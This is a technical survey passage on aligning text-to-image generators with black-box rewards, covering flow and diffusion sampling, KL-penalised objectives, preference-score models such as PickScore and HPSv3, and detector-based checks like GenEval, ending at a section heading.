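# Aligning image generators with text descriptions using black-box rewards

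## Matching images to text when only a score is available

A text-to-image generator turns a text prompt and random noise into an image. Text alignment is how well the image matches the prompt in its objects, their number, their attributes, their relations to one another and any written words. Generated images often fail to match their prompts. One remedy is to score how well each image agrees with its prompt and use an optimiser to change the generator or its inputs so that this score, called the reward, rises. In many cases the optimiser receives only the score, with no indication of which part of the image was wrong or how to correct it.

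### How an image can miss its prompt

The prompt "three red cups to the left of a blue bowl" specifies a count, two colours and a position, and an image can get any of these wrong. The generator may draw two or four cups. It may put the right colours on the wrong objects, making the bowl red and the cups blue, which researchers call an attribute-binding error. It may place the cups to the right of the bowl, or leave the bowl out. Any of these images can still look like a good photograph and pass a check of visual quality alone.

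*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) breaks such prompts into "atoms", which are the individual objects, attributes, counts and relations, and treats an image as correct only if every atom is correct. The cup prompt has six atoms, so a generator that got each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole prompt right only 53% of the time. In the paper's human study of eight generators, on prompts of three to ten atoms, the best generator got 35.8% of whole prompts right.

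Image generators now handle simple prompts much better. Scores on GenEval, an older benchmark of short prompts, have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90, according to *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026). But on that paper's own 801 prompts, written to be as hard as possible (for instance, 23 dice that add up to 131), the best image generator satisfied every requirement in 23.9% of the scored tasks. Counting and exact placement are still the weakest points of even leading models, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), and *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar difficulties.

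A plausible reason is that these generators have no internal representation of "exactly three". Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, point out that every such constraint has to come from a smooth, learned mapping between text and pixels. Consistent with this, when Hu and colleagues had the language model GPT-6 Astra write a program to draw the picture, it scored 40.5 on the same test, although the pictures were less attractive. However, GPT-6 Astra may also be better than an image generator at working out what a prompt requires, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of drawing with code.

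*Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) lists alternatives to rewards, including methods that adjust the generator's internal attention during generation and methods that supply a layout of boxes along with the prompt. The first kind needs access to the generator's internals and the second needs an extra input, whereas a reward needs only a way to check the finished image.

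### From noise to a finished image

Most current generators are diffusion models or flow models. A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers. The generator then starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, using the encoded prompt at each step. This usually happens in a compressed form of the image called a latent.

The flow version is the easier one to write down, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, set it out compactly. In training, take a real image x_0 and a sample of noise x_1, and mix them:

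x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·x_1

At t = 0 the mixture is the image, and at t = 1 it is noise. The velocity along this line is x_1 − x_0, which points from the image to the noise. A neural network takes the mixture, t and the prompt as input, and learns to predict the velocity by minimising the squared error. To make a new image, the generator draws fresh noise at t = 1, predicts the velocity, takes a small step back towards t = 0, and repeats. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model used in many experiments on this subject, takes 40 steps by default.

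A diffusion model works much the same way. Its network typically predicts the noise in the mixture, and many samplers add a little fresh noise after each step. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) switched off their fine-tuning for different ranges of steps and found that the early steps governed the content of the picture and the late ones its fine detail.

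Training on a reward usually means making high-scoring images more probable and low-scoring ones less so, which requires calculating how an image's probability depends on the generator's weights. Language models allow this calculation directly, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Diffusion and flow models have no equally direct calculation, which *DiffusionNFT* (2025) describes as a central challenge in applying reinforcement learning to them.

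With a sampler that adds noise at each step, infinitely many paths can lead to the same finished image. *Improving GFlowNets for Text-to-Image Diffusion Alignment* (2024) writes the image's probability as an integral over every possible sequence of noisy intermediate images, which nobody can evaluate exactly for a real generator. With a deterministic sampler, each image has a single path, and its probability has a formula. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) gives the formula for diffusion models, which adjusts the log-probability of the initial noise by how much the flow spreads or squeezes the space around it along the path. This spreading is the divergence of the velocity, the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix with one row and one column for every number in the image. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels in three colour channels has 786,432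 such numbers. Latents are smaller, but *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) still describes the computation as increasingly hard as the dimension grows. Random estimates of the sum take less computation, but *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) points out two further sources of error, since the network and the numerical path are both approximate.

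A single denoising step is far simpler. Given the current noisy image x_t and the prompt c, a common sampler computes a mean μ for the next image and adds Gaussian noise of known variance σ². The log-probability of the step is then, up to a constant,

−‖next image − μ‖² / (2σ²)

and both this number and its gradient with respect to the weights are cheap to compute. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, built their method on this fact: they treat each denoising step as one decision in a sequence and give the reward at the end. A deterministic flow has no such noise. Liu and colleagues therefore add some at each step and correct the velocity to compensate, so that in theory the distribution of noisy images at every t stays as it was. The step becomes Gaussian, and the generator still draws from the same distribution. Another route is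 to estimate the log-probability of the finished image from how well the network predicts velocities after someone has added noise to that image, which Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, compare with the step-by-step calculation.

### The reward as a black box

Write r(x, c) for the reward of image x under prompt c, and p(x | c) for the probability that the generator draws x when given c. The basic problem is to choose the generator so as to maximise the expected reward

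E[r(x, c)], with c drawn from a set of prompts and x drawn from p(x | c).

Black and colleagues state the aim in this form, and *PromptEcho* (2026) still uses it. The expectation averages over prompts as well as images, so a generator that draws cups well but everything else badly still scores poorly.

A black-box reward gives the optimiser a score for an image but no gradient, which is the list of how much the score would change for a small change in each number that makes up the image. Several common ways of checking an image do not provide a gradient.

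Object counting is the simplest case. A detector marks the cups in an image and a program counts them. Liu and colleagues use the reward 1 − |N_found − N_asked| / N_asked, so an image with two cups gets a reward of 2/3 if the prompt specified three. Darkening one pixel slightly leaves the count at two. The reward is flat almost everywhere and jumps when the detector registers a third cup, so its slope can't guide changes to the image. Rewards based on text recognition have the same problem. The reward for written words is one minus the number of character edits needed to correct the text, divided by its length, so a sign that reads "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" scores 0.75.

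Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text and answer in text. They are often available only through a company's interface, which returns an answer but no internal values. Even an open VLM can end up as a black box. Black and colleagues had a VLM describe each image, then measured how closely the description matched the prompt. Derivatives cannot pass from that score back to the image through the written description. When the reward comes from human clicks, a person's choice between two pictures cannot be differentiated at all.

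A reward that has a gradient can still serve as a black box if the optimiser uses only its score. One of Black and colleagues' rewards was a predictor of aesthetic quality, a linear function on top of a neural network, and they used only its value even though it had a gradient. The gradient can also be blocked outside the reward. *GDB-Reward* (2026) describes a system that learns to write prompts for a fixed generator, where gradients cannot pass back through the generator or the words of the prompt.

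Where a gradient does exist, using it is much faster. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) passed the gradient of the reward back through the sampling steps into the generator's weights. Their method, DRaFT, raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than Black and colleagues' reinforcement learning. Prabhudesai and colleagues used much the same approach in AlignProp. A naive version would have needed about a terabyte of graphics memory to store the intermediate results of every step, but they reduced this to about 15 gigabytes by training a small set of added weights and recomputing some results on demand. Passing the gradient through all the steps also made the generator collapse within two rounds of training, so that it produced the same image for every prompt. Prabhudesai and colleagues prevented this by stopping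 the gradient at a random step. Clark and colleagues argue that many rewards are differentiable, or have a differentiable approximation, and that reinforcement learning then discards useful information. This is persuasive for an aesthetic score but less so for a count, where the smooth substitute is one more approximation that the optimiser can exploit. The argument does not apply to a VLM that the optimiser can reach only through an interface.

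### Weights, noise and prompt

An optimiser that has only scores can change three things, one of which is the generator's weights. Changing the weights benefits every later user, and generating an image takes no more compute than before. Of the three options, this one takes the most compute up front. The usual methods are policy-gradient algorithms from reinforcement learning.

Another option is to change the starting noise and leave the model's weights fixed. Different starting noise gives different images for the same prompt, so the simplest method, best-of-N, generates several images and keeps the one with the highest score. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) lists best-of-N alongside methods that use gradients to adjust the initial noise or the latents directly. Methods that work on the noise need no training, but they must be rerun for every new prompt.

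It can also change the prompt. Hu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite their hard prompts for the generator GPT-Image-2.5 while keeping the original requirements. The share of tasks with every requirement met rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. The gains were large where the rewriter could do the reasoning in advance, as with the dice, and very small for spatial and three-dimensional problems. A second rewriter, PromptEnhancer-32B, brought almost no improvement. No reward guided either rewriter in this test, but the result shows how much changing the prompt alone can affect the output. *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model* (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that do use a reward, such as OPT2I, in which a language model repeatedly revises the prompt to raise a consistency score.

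### Staying close to the base model

Maximising expected reward alone does not preserve variety in a generator's outputs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show for language models that the optimum puts all the probability on the output with the highest reward, or on several outputs if they tie, even when the reward is perfect. In the cups example, a generator that always returns the same correct picture, with the same cups on the same table, gets the same reward as one that returns a thousand different correct pictures.

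The usual correction is a penalty for moving away from the base model, meaning the generator before any optimisation. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance:

KL(p, p_base) = E[log p(x) − log p_base(x)], with x drawn from p.

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the new generator can draw images that the base model never would. The penalised objective, for a fixed prompt, is

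J(p) = E[r(x)] − β·KL(p, p_base)

where β sets the price of moving away. Not every method includes the penalty. Wu and colleagues contrast Black and colleagues' method, which maximises the reward alone, with DPOK, a method from the same year that adds a KL term.

The best possible p has a simple form, and the derivation takes three steps. First write out the KL term and take β outside, using the fact that r(x) equals β·log exp(r(x)/β):

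J(p) = β·E[ log( p_base(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / p(x) ) ]

The product p_base(x)·exp(r(x)/β) does not add up to one over all images, so it is not yet a probability. Call its total Z, and define p_opt(x) = p_base(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z. Substituting this gives

J(p) = β·log Z − β·KL(p, p_opt)

The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive and is zero only when p equals p_opt, so the optimum is p_opt, which is the base model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), up to a constant. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) carries out this calculation for diffusion models with β set to 1. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) uses the common name for the result, the exponential tilt. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the form to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to work on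 control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007.

Suppose the base model draws the cups and bowl correctly in 10% of its attempts, and the reward is 1 for a correct image and 0 for any other. The tilt multiplies the probability of every correct image by exp(1/β), leaves the others unchanged, and then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to one. At β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4, and the share of correct images becomes 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.9), or about 45%. At β = 0.2 the factor is 148 and the share is about 94%. The table adds a harder prompt, which the base model gets right once in a thousand attempts.

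| β | Factor exp(1/β) | Correct at the optimum, base model 10% | Correct at the optimum, base model 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 94% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | 96% |

At the optimum, two images with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model, so the correct images are as varied as the base model's correct images. An image the base model can never generate stays impossible at any β. The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

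As β approaches zero, the optimum in this example becomes the base model restricted to its correct images. Zhang and colleagues train a generator to draw images with probability proportional to a non-negative reward. In one variant, the probability is proportional to the base model's probability times the reward, so with rewards of 1 for correct images and 0 for the rest, training targets the restricted base model directly.

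In practice an optimiser only approaches p_opt, because Z is a sum over all possible images that nobody can compute, and a network with limited capacity may not be able to represent the tilted distribution. The KL divergence between the distributions of finished images is hard to compute for the same reason as an image's probability. Liu and colleagues instead compute a divergence at each step, which is a squared distance between two means because the steps are Gaussian. The expected sum of these divergences is at least as large as the divergence between the distributions of finished images, so it can overstate how far the model has moved but not understate it.

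### The reward and the judgement it replaces

Korbak and colleagues separate two ways this procedure can go wrong. The optimiser may fail to reach the target distribution, or the target may be the wrong one. The second problem involves the reward. People want an image that someone who has read the prompt would accept as correct, and the reward is a measurable proxy that agrees with that judgement only in part.

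Kamath and colleagues compared GenEval's scores with more than 23,000 human annotations. GenEval checks images with an object detector trained on a fixed collection of photographs. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in 2022, the automatic and human scores differed by 2.4 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, released in 2025, the automatic score was 75.4% and the human score was 93.1%. The newer model's images were less like the detector's training data, and in one example the detector mistook a dining table for a bench. The human annotators did not always agree either, and all three gave the same answer on 85.1% of the items.

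Liu and colleagues raised the GenEval accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95%, using GenEval's own detection pipeline as the training reward. The training and test prompts were different, so the generator had not simply memorised the test. However, the same pipeline scored the images in both training and testing, so the 95% measures how often the images satisfy that pipeline.

Optimisation can also amplify an error in the proxy. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term reward hacking for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy makes performance on the true objective worse. A milder form appears in the example of the cups. Suppose the checker accepts the 10% of images that are correct and another 10% in which it counts a red bowl partly hidden behind two cups as a third cup. The tilt multiplies the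 probability of both groups by the same factor. At β = 0.2, the average reward rises from 0.20 to 0.97, while the share of correct images rises from 10% to only 49%. Lowering β further brings the average reward arbitrarily close to 1, but the share of correct images never passes 50%.

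## Scores from image-text similarity and human preferences

Many rewards give the whole image a single number. Some measure how similar an image is to its prompt, and others predict which of two images a person would prefer. Both kinds are quick to compute.

### Similarity between an image and its prompt

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million captioned images from the web so that an image's vector would be close to its own caption's vector and far from those of other captions. Closeness means the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

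Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used this cosine to grade captions that a machine had written for photographs. Researchers later applied the same score in the other direction, to grade images made from text. With v for the image's vector and c for the text's, each 512 numbers long, the formula is

CLIPScore = 2.5 · max(cos(c, v), 0)

The cosines in their data ran from about 0 to 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 stretches the scores to a range of roughly 0 to 1. The floor at zero hardly matters, since they never observed a negative cosine. An image with a cosine of 0.30 scores 0.75, and one with 0.28 scores 0.70. A single consumer graphics card could score about 4,000 image-text pairs a minute.

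One test of CLIP's image-text similarity score replaced a noun in a correct caption with a plausible wrong one, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". The correct caption scored higher in 87.2% of 32,000 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, so the score does respond to which objects are present. The test did not cover counts, word order or attribute binding, and there are reasons to expect CLIP to do worse on them.

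During CLIP's training, each image only has to lie closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the same batch. If the caption is "three red cups beside a blue bowl", the others will mostly be about dogs, beaches and cars, so detecting cups, a bowl, red and blue is enough to find the right one. The link between colour and object would matter only if the batch also contained "three blue cups beside a red bowl", and such near-copies are rare. An encoder that added up one vector per word would give those two captions the same vector. CLIP's text encoder takes word order into account, so the vectors differ, but training does little to push them far apart. Counts have the same problem, because few batches contain two captions that differ only in a number.

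The comparison is also coarse. The calculation compares text and image only in the final cosine similarity, so it never matches the word "red" with the part of the picture that shows the cups.

### Turning choices into scores

A preference score comes from a model trained on people's choices between images made for the same prompt. For *ImageReward* (2023), Xu, Liu and colleagues hired annotators to rank four to nine images for each of many prompts written by real users. A full ranking of nine images gives 36 pairwise comparisons. For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues built a web application in which a user types a prompt, receives two images and picks one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again. These users know what picture they had in mind, while a hired annotator can only infer it from the prompt.

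The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each image a score r and assumes that

P(image 1 preferred to image 2) = σ(r_1 − r_2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_1 − r_2)))

where σ is the sigmoid function. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 0.5 means that people prefer the higher-scoring image about 62% of the time, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%.

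The scores come from a neural network that takes the image and the prompt. For each pair in the training data, the loss is

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.47 if the network scores the preferred image 0.5 higher than the other, and 0.97 if it scores it 0.5 lower. The magnitude of the loss's slope with respect to the score difference equals the probability the network gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.38 in the first case and 0.62 in the second. Confident mistakes therefore change the weights most. Kirstain and colleagues handled ties by setting the target probability to one half for each image.

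This loss depends only on score differences between images for the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every image for one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so the choices do not determine whether an image of a cat for one prompt should score above an image of a castle for another.

The size of the score differences also affects optimisation. Under the model, the odds that people prefer image 1 are exp(r_1 − r_2), so a lead of 0.5 means odds of 1.65 to 1. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the best generator multiplies the probability of image 1 relative to image 2 by the same 1.65. With β = 0.1, the factor is exp(5), or 148, so a preference that would divide a hundred people 62 to 38 almost eliminates the less popular image.

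### ImageReward, PickScore and the HPS series

The first widely used preference scores date from 2023. ImageReward learned from 136,892 pairs of images covering 8,878 prompts. It is built on BLIP, a pretrained network in which the image features and the words of the prompt interact before a small network produces the score. Xu and colleagues found that the model overfitted quickly, so they froze part of BLIP. On 6,399 comparisons from prompts outside the training set, ImageReward gave the preferred image the higher score 65.1% of the time. Two of the annotators agreed with each other about as often, at 65.3%.

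PickScore keeps CLIP's two encoders and adjusts their weights using 583,747 choices from 4,375 users of the web application. Training took less than an hour on eight data-centre graphics cards. Kirstain and colleagues report that PickScore predicted 500 held-out choices with 70.5% accuracy, slightly better than the 68.0% achieved by human annotators, who were friends and colleagues of theirs and did not know what the users wanted. A prediction earns half a point when either it or the user's choice is a tie, but not both, and random guessing scores 56.8%.

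Both datasets relied heavily on Stable Diffusion and its variants. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) collected 798,090 choices among 433,760 images from nine generators and a set of real photographs, and again fine-tuned a CLIP model. The resulting model, HPSv2, reached 83.3% accuracy on the paper's own test set, HPDv2, where one annotator agreed with another 78.1% of the time and with the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time. The higher accuracy is thus partly due to easier comparisons, and the 83.3% cannot be compared directly with the 65.1%.

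*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger backbone, the 7-billion-parameter vision-language model Qwen2-VL. Its dataset, HPDv3, has 1.17 million pairs from 1.08 million images, including high-quality photographs and the outputs of newer generators such as FLUX. HPSv3 represents each image's score as a bell curve and averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the curves of the two images being compared. A wide curve pulls the prediction towards 50%, which reduces the damage from pairs that annotators labelled inconsistently.

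Most of the improvement comes from the backbone. With the same training set-up, a CLIP backbone reached 63.5% on the HPDv3 test set, no better than the older HPSv2, while the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL reached 66.3% and the 7-billion version 76.9%. Replacing the bell curves with ordinary scores lowered the result by only 0.6 points.

The table gives the percentage of human choices that each score predicted correctly. It includes plain CLIP and an aesthetic predictor from LAION, a group that publishes large open collections of captioned images. The predictor is a small network that takes CLIP's image features as input and estimates how attractive people find a picture. It does not use the prompt.

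| Score | HPDv3 test | HPDv2 test | Pick-a-Pic test | ImageReward test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 48.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.1 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 or 65.1 | 66.8 |

HPSv3 has two figures for Pick-a-Pic. Ma and colleagues report 72.8%, but Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, ran the released model under the official Pick-a-Pic rules and got 65.1%. The lower figure puts HPSv3 below PickScore, which was trained on Pick-a-Pic. Each of the four scores does best, or nearly best, on data collected in the same way as its training data. HPSv3's training set also included samples from the three older datasets, so its results on them are weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar source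 of images.

### Beauty can outweigh the prompt

People choosing between two images consider both how well each matches the prompt and how good it looks, so a score trained on their choices reflects both. Suppose the prompt specifies three cups, and the score subtracts 0.8 for a wrong count and adds 1.3 for better light and composition. A beautiful picture of four cups then scores 0.5 higher than a plain picture of three. If 62% of people would choose the beautiful picture, the score predicts preference correctly, but it is the wrong reward for someone who needs three cups.

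The instructions to annotators favoured this outcome. Wu, Hao and colleagues told annotators to rank an image higher if it had clearly greater aesthetic appeal and fidelity, even if the other matched the prompt better. In one of their examples, for "a cat with two horns on its head", an image with elf ears instead of horns wins because the other image is blurred and badly malformed. Annotators were to decide by the prompt only when the images looked about equally good. Xu and colleagues' guide also ranks fidelity and harmlessness above text alignment for most tasks, but makes an exception when one image matches the text clearly better and is only slightly worse in other respects. Kirstain and colleagues gave no such rule, but they also noticed that PickScore often ranks the more attractive image above the one CLIP favours, sometimes at the expense of faithfulness to the prompt.

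The LAION predictor scores an image's attractiveness without using the prompt, yet it predicted 76.8% of the annotators' choices in HPDv2, more than CLIP or ImageReward. The annotators may still have considered the prompts, because a stronger generator tends to make images that are both more attractive and more accurate, so choosing the more attractive image often means choosing the more accurate one too. On Pick-a-Pic, however, where users judged images for their own prompts, the same predictor did no better than chance. When Kirstain and colleagues used different scores to pick one image from several candidates, raters preferred PickScore's selection to the aesthetic predictor's 85.1% of the time.

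Training experiments show that the two components can move in opposite directions. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, optimised a generator for CLIP similarity alone. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3% and another alignment score by 6.2%, while HPS had fallen by 2.8% and a second preference score by 4.4%. Hong and colleagues saw the reverse when they trained the generator Janus-Pro on HPSv2. Preference and aesthetic scores rose, but measures of correct composition and agreement with the prompt fell, and the images became over-saturated. A higher preference score is therefore weak evidence that a generator follows its prompts better.

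### Preference models that answer in words

HPSv3 uses a VLM only to extract features, and a small added network turns them into a score. Other recent models have the VLM itself answer. UnifiedReward, from *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025), starts from the 7-billion-parameter VLM LLaVA-OneVision and covers both images and video. It takes about one second to answer directly and three if it also writes a short explanation, which is slow for an optimiser that has to score hundreds of thousands of images. A successor, from *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), writes out its reasoning on several aspects of the image before scoring. Training it to do this also made its direct answers more accurate, so it may not need to write out the long reasoning every time.

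*RewardDance* (2025) uses the probability that a VLM assigns to "yes" as its next word as the reward. This needs no separate scoring network, because VLMs already predict the next word, and it gives a continuous number rather than a plain yes or no. The paper tested models from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters and added task instructions, reference examples and written reasoning to the input. Larger models and richer inputs both improved the reward and the images that generators produced after training on it. Question-based scores use answers in a similar way, but for separate details of the prompt.

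An overall preference also doesn't show what the person cared about, which may be readable text in a poster or the expression on a face in a storybook picture. *DyCoRM* (Qian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) makes these criteria explicit. Given a prompt and two images, its model first lists criteria, then compares the images under one criterion, several, or overall. The model is built on InternVL-3, a VLM with 8 billion parameters. Annotators supplied 94,572 criteria for 23,378 image pairs.

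On held-out pairs from this dataset, DyCoRM agreed with people's overall preference 79.1% of the time, compared with 73.2% for HPSv3. On single criteria, where the possible answers were first image, second image or tie, its accuracy was 69.7%, while the older scores got about 50%. The older scores had no built-in way to use a criterion, so Qian and colleagues added it to the end of the prompt. Training DyCoRM without the step of writing criteria lowered its single-criterion accuracy by 2.5 points but its overall accuracy by only 0.6, so most of its overall lead must come from something else.

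The comparison also contains figures that are hard to explain. For 15 of the 16 rival models, single-criterion accuracy is exactly 1.3 points higher when people preferred the first image than when they preferred the second. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce the same gap. On HPDv3, the paper reports 77.2% accuracy and a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.751, but that accuracy would give a kappa of about 0.54 if the choices between two images were evenly balanced. Using separate criteria is reasonable, but the size of DyCoRM's advantage needs confirmation.

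DyCoRM is also awkward to use as a reward because its default version compares two images without scoring either one, so an optimiser needs another image to compare each new one with. Qian and colleagues instead used it to select images. On 100 prompts, with images from eight open generators, five expert annotators preferred its selections to those of HPSv3, PickScore and ImageReward, most clearly when the task included specific criteria.

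### Preference models built from a generator

An image generator has to connect words with shapes, colours and layout, so its internal features may also help to judge images. DiT-Reward tests this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. It converts the image into the generator's latent form and mixes in 0.5% noise, because the generator was trained on noisy inputs. The generator then processes the noisy latent together with the prompt. DiT-Reward takes the image features from four of the generator's 38 layers, averages them over all positions, and feeds the result to a small network that outputs the score. Yang and colleagues trained DiT-Reward with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same data mixture as HPSv3.

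The method reached 77.6% accuracy on the HPDv3 test, slightly above HPSv3's 76.9%. Accuracy was still 72.3% when the generator's weights were frozen and only the small network was trained, so the generator already held much of the information needed. The method is also faster when the generator being trained uses the same latent form, because scoring doesn't require a finished picture. It took 54 milliseconds per image, compared with 89 for HPSv3.

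Yang and colleagues then used each score to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash rate the images from 1 to 10. GPT-5's overall rating, averaged over 18 checkpoints, was 7.41 with DiT-Reward and 7.18 with HPSv3. The generator scored 7.29 before training, so by this measure HPSv3 made it slightly worse on average. DiT-Reward did better than HPSv3 on realism, visual quality and detail. Both raters scored it about 0.1 lower on prompt alignment, and this gap appeared mainly late in training.

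The two scores learned from the same data and predicted human choices with almost the same accuracy, yet they changed the generator's output in different ways. Yang and colleagues suggest that the generator's features encode more about plausible structure, while a VLM is better at following text. Averaging the image features over all positions may also discard details of which object has which colour and where it is, much as CLIP's single vector does. Yang and colleagues propose adding the text features to the score as a possible remedy.

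### Gaps between candidates

An optimiser learns from the differences between candidate images, so a score that barely separates them is of little use, even if its average is right. Xu and colleagues compared 1,000 images from each of six generators and found that CLIP's scores for a given generator's images were much closer together than ImageReward's. Average CLIP scores also ranked Stable Diffusion 1.4 first among the six, while people ranked it fourth. Ma and colleagues found a similar weakness in HPSv2, which gave identical scores to the newer generators Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX-dev, although people could tell them apart.

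Some scores rank flawed images above good ones. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs in which one image was sound and the other had visible defects, such as distorted objects or duplicated limbs. HPSv2 gave the sound image the higher score in 53% of the pairs, which is close to chance, and the LAION predictor did so in only 42%. ImageReward did better, with 133 right, 62 wrong and 7 ties. UnifiedReward was right on 86 pairs and wrong on 24, but it gave equal scores on the other 92, and a tie does not steer an optimiser towards the sound image.

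Score gaps can also be too large, especially between prompts. Ba and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest achievable score differed between prompts. If an optimiser pushes every image towards the same target score, it can reach that target for some prompts only by exploiting errors in the score. The Bradley–Terry loss makes such differences likely because it compares images only within a prompt and does not fix the general level of each prompt's scores. An excellent image for one prompt can therefore score below a mediocre image for another, and an optimiser that compares raw scores across prompts would treat the excellent image as worse.

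## Scores from questions, object detectors and rubrics

Similarity and preference scores rate the whole image at once, so good lighting can outweigh a wrong count. Other scores check each part of a prompt separately, using an object detector or questions put to a VLM. We can compare these scores using the prompt "two red apples left of a blue cup" and an image of three red apples to the left of a blue cup. The colours and positions are right, but the count is wrong.

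### Checking an image with an object detector

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) builds an automatic check from existing vision models. It starts with Mask2Former, a detector trained on MS COCO photographs to recognize 80 everyday object categories. For each object it finds, the detector gives a category, a confidence, a bounding box and a mask marking the object's pixels. GenEval keeps objects with a confidence above 0.3.

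To check a count, a program counts the detector's boxes in the requested category. When an image contains several objects of the same kind, the detector tends to add low-confidence boxes, so GenEval raises the confidence threshold to 0.9 for counting prompts. This increased agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, from 0.37 to 0.65.

To check a colour, GenEval crops the image to the object's box and uses the mask to paint the background grey. CLIP then compares the crop with phrases such as "a photo of a red apple" for ten colours, and GenEval takes the colour from the closest match. Cropping and masking raised kappa on prompts with two coloured objects from 0.01 to 0.49, because they keep the other object out of view.

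To check a position, GenEval compares the centres of the boxes. With x for the horizontal position of a centre and w for the width of a box, an apple is left of the cup if

x_apple < x_cup − 0.1·(w_apple + w_cup)

If the apple is 100 pixels wide and the cup 120, the centres must be more than 22 pixels apart. This margin stops GenEval from assigning a direction when two objects overlap so much that people see neither as on the left.

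An image scores 1 if it passes every check its prompt requires and 0 otherwise. The three-apple image fails the count, so it would score 0 on the whole example prompt. GenEval has no such prompt, because its 553 prompts come from six templates and none combines a number, a colour and a position. Only the counting template penalises extra objects, so an image with three books and two laptops passes for "a photo of a book and a laptop", and the three-apple image would pass for "a photo of an apple left of a cup".

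Each step can fail. The detector can merge overlapping objects of the same kind into one box, so it may count three apples in a pile as two. A mask can include the hole in a cup's handle, so the background showing through it affects the colour check. A detector trained on photographs makes more mistakes on clip art. It also recognises only a fixed set of categories, so it can count people but not the fingers on a hand. GenEval's agreement with human judgments has also weakened as generators have changed.

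### Partial credit for counts and written words

If a prompt requests two apples, a score of 0 or 1 does not distinguish an image of three apples from an image of six. Liu and colleagues used a count reward in training that does. It divides the error in the count by the number requested and subtracts the result from one. An image with one or three apples therefore scores 0.5, and an image with none or four scores 0. The formula as written has no lower limit, so five apples score −0.5, lower than the score for none. The effect of a mistake also depends on the number requested, because one extra apple lowers the score by 0.5 when the prompt specifies two but by only 0.1 when it specifies ten.

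For prompts about colour or position, Liu and colleagues give part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the colour or position is also right. An image with the wrong number gets no credit for correct colours.

Their reward for written words falls with the number of character edits needed to correct the text, down to a minimum of 0. Suppose the apple prompt also asked for a sign saying "FRESH APPLES". A blank sign would score 0, and so would a sign with the correct words written twice, because the second copy has to be deleted. The reward does not depend on anything else in the picture, including the apples.

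### Comparing a description with the prompt

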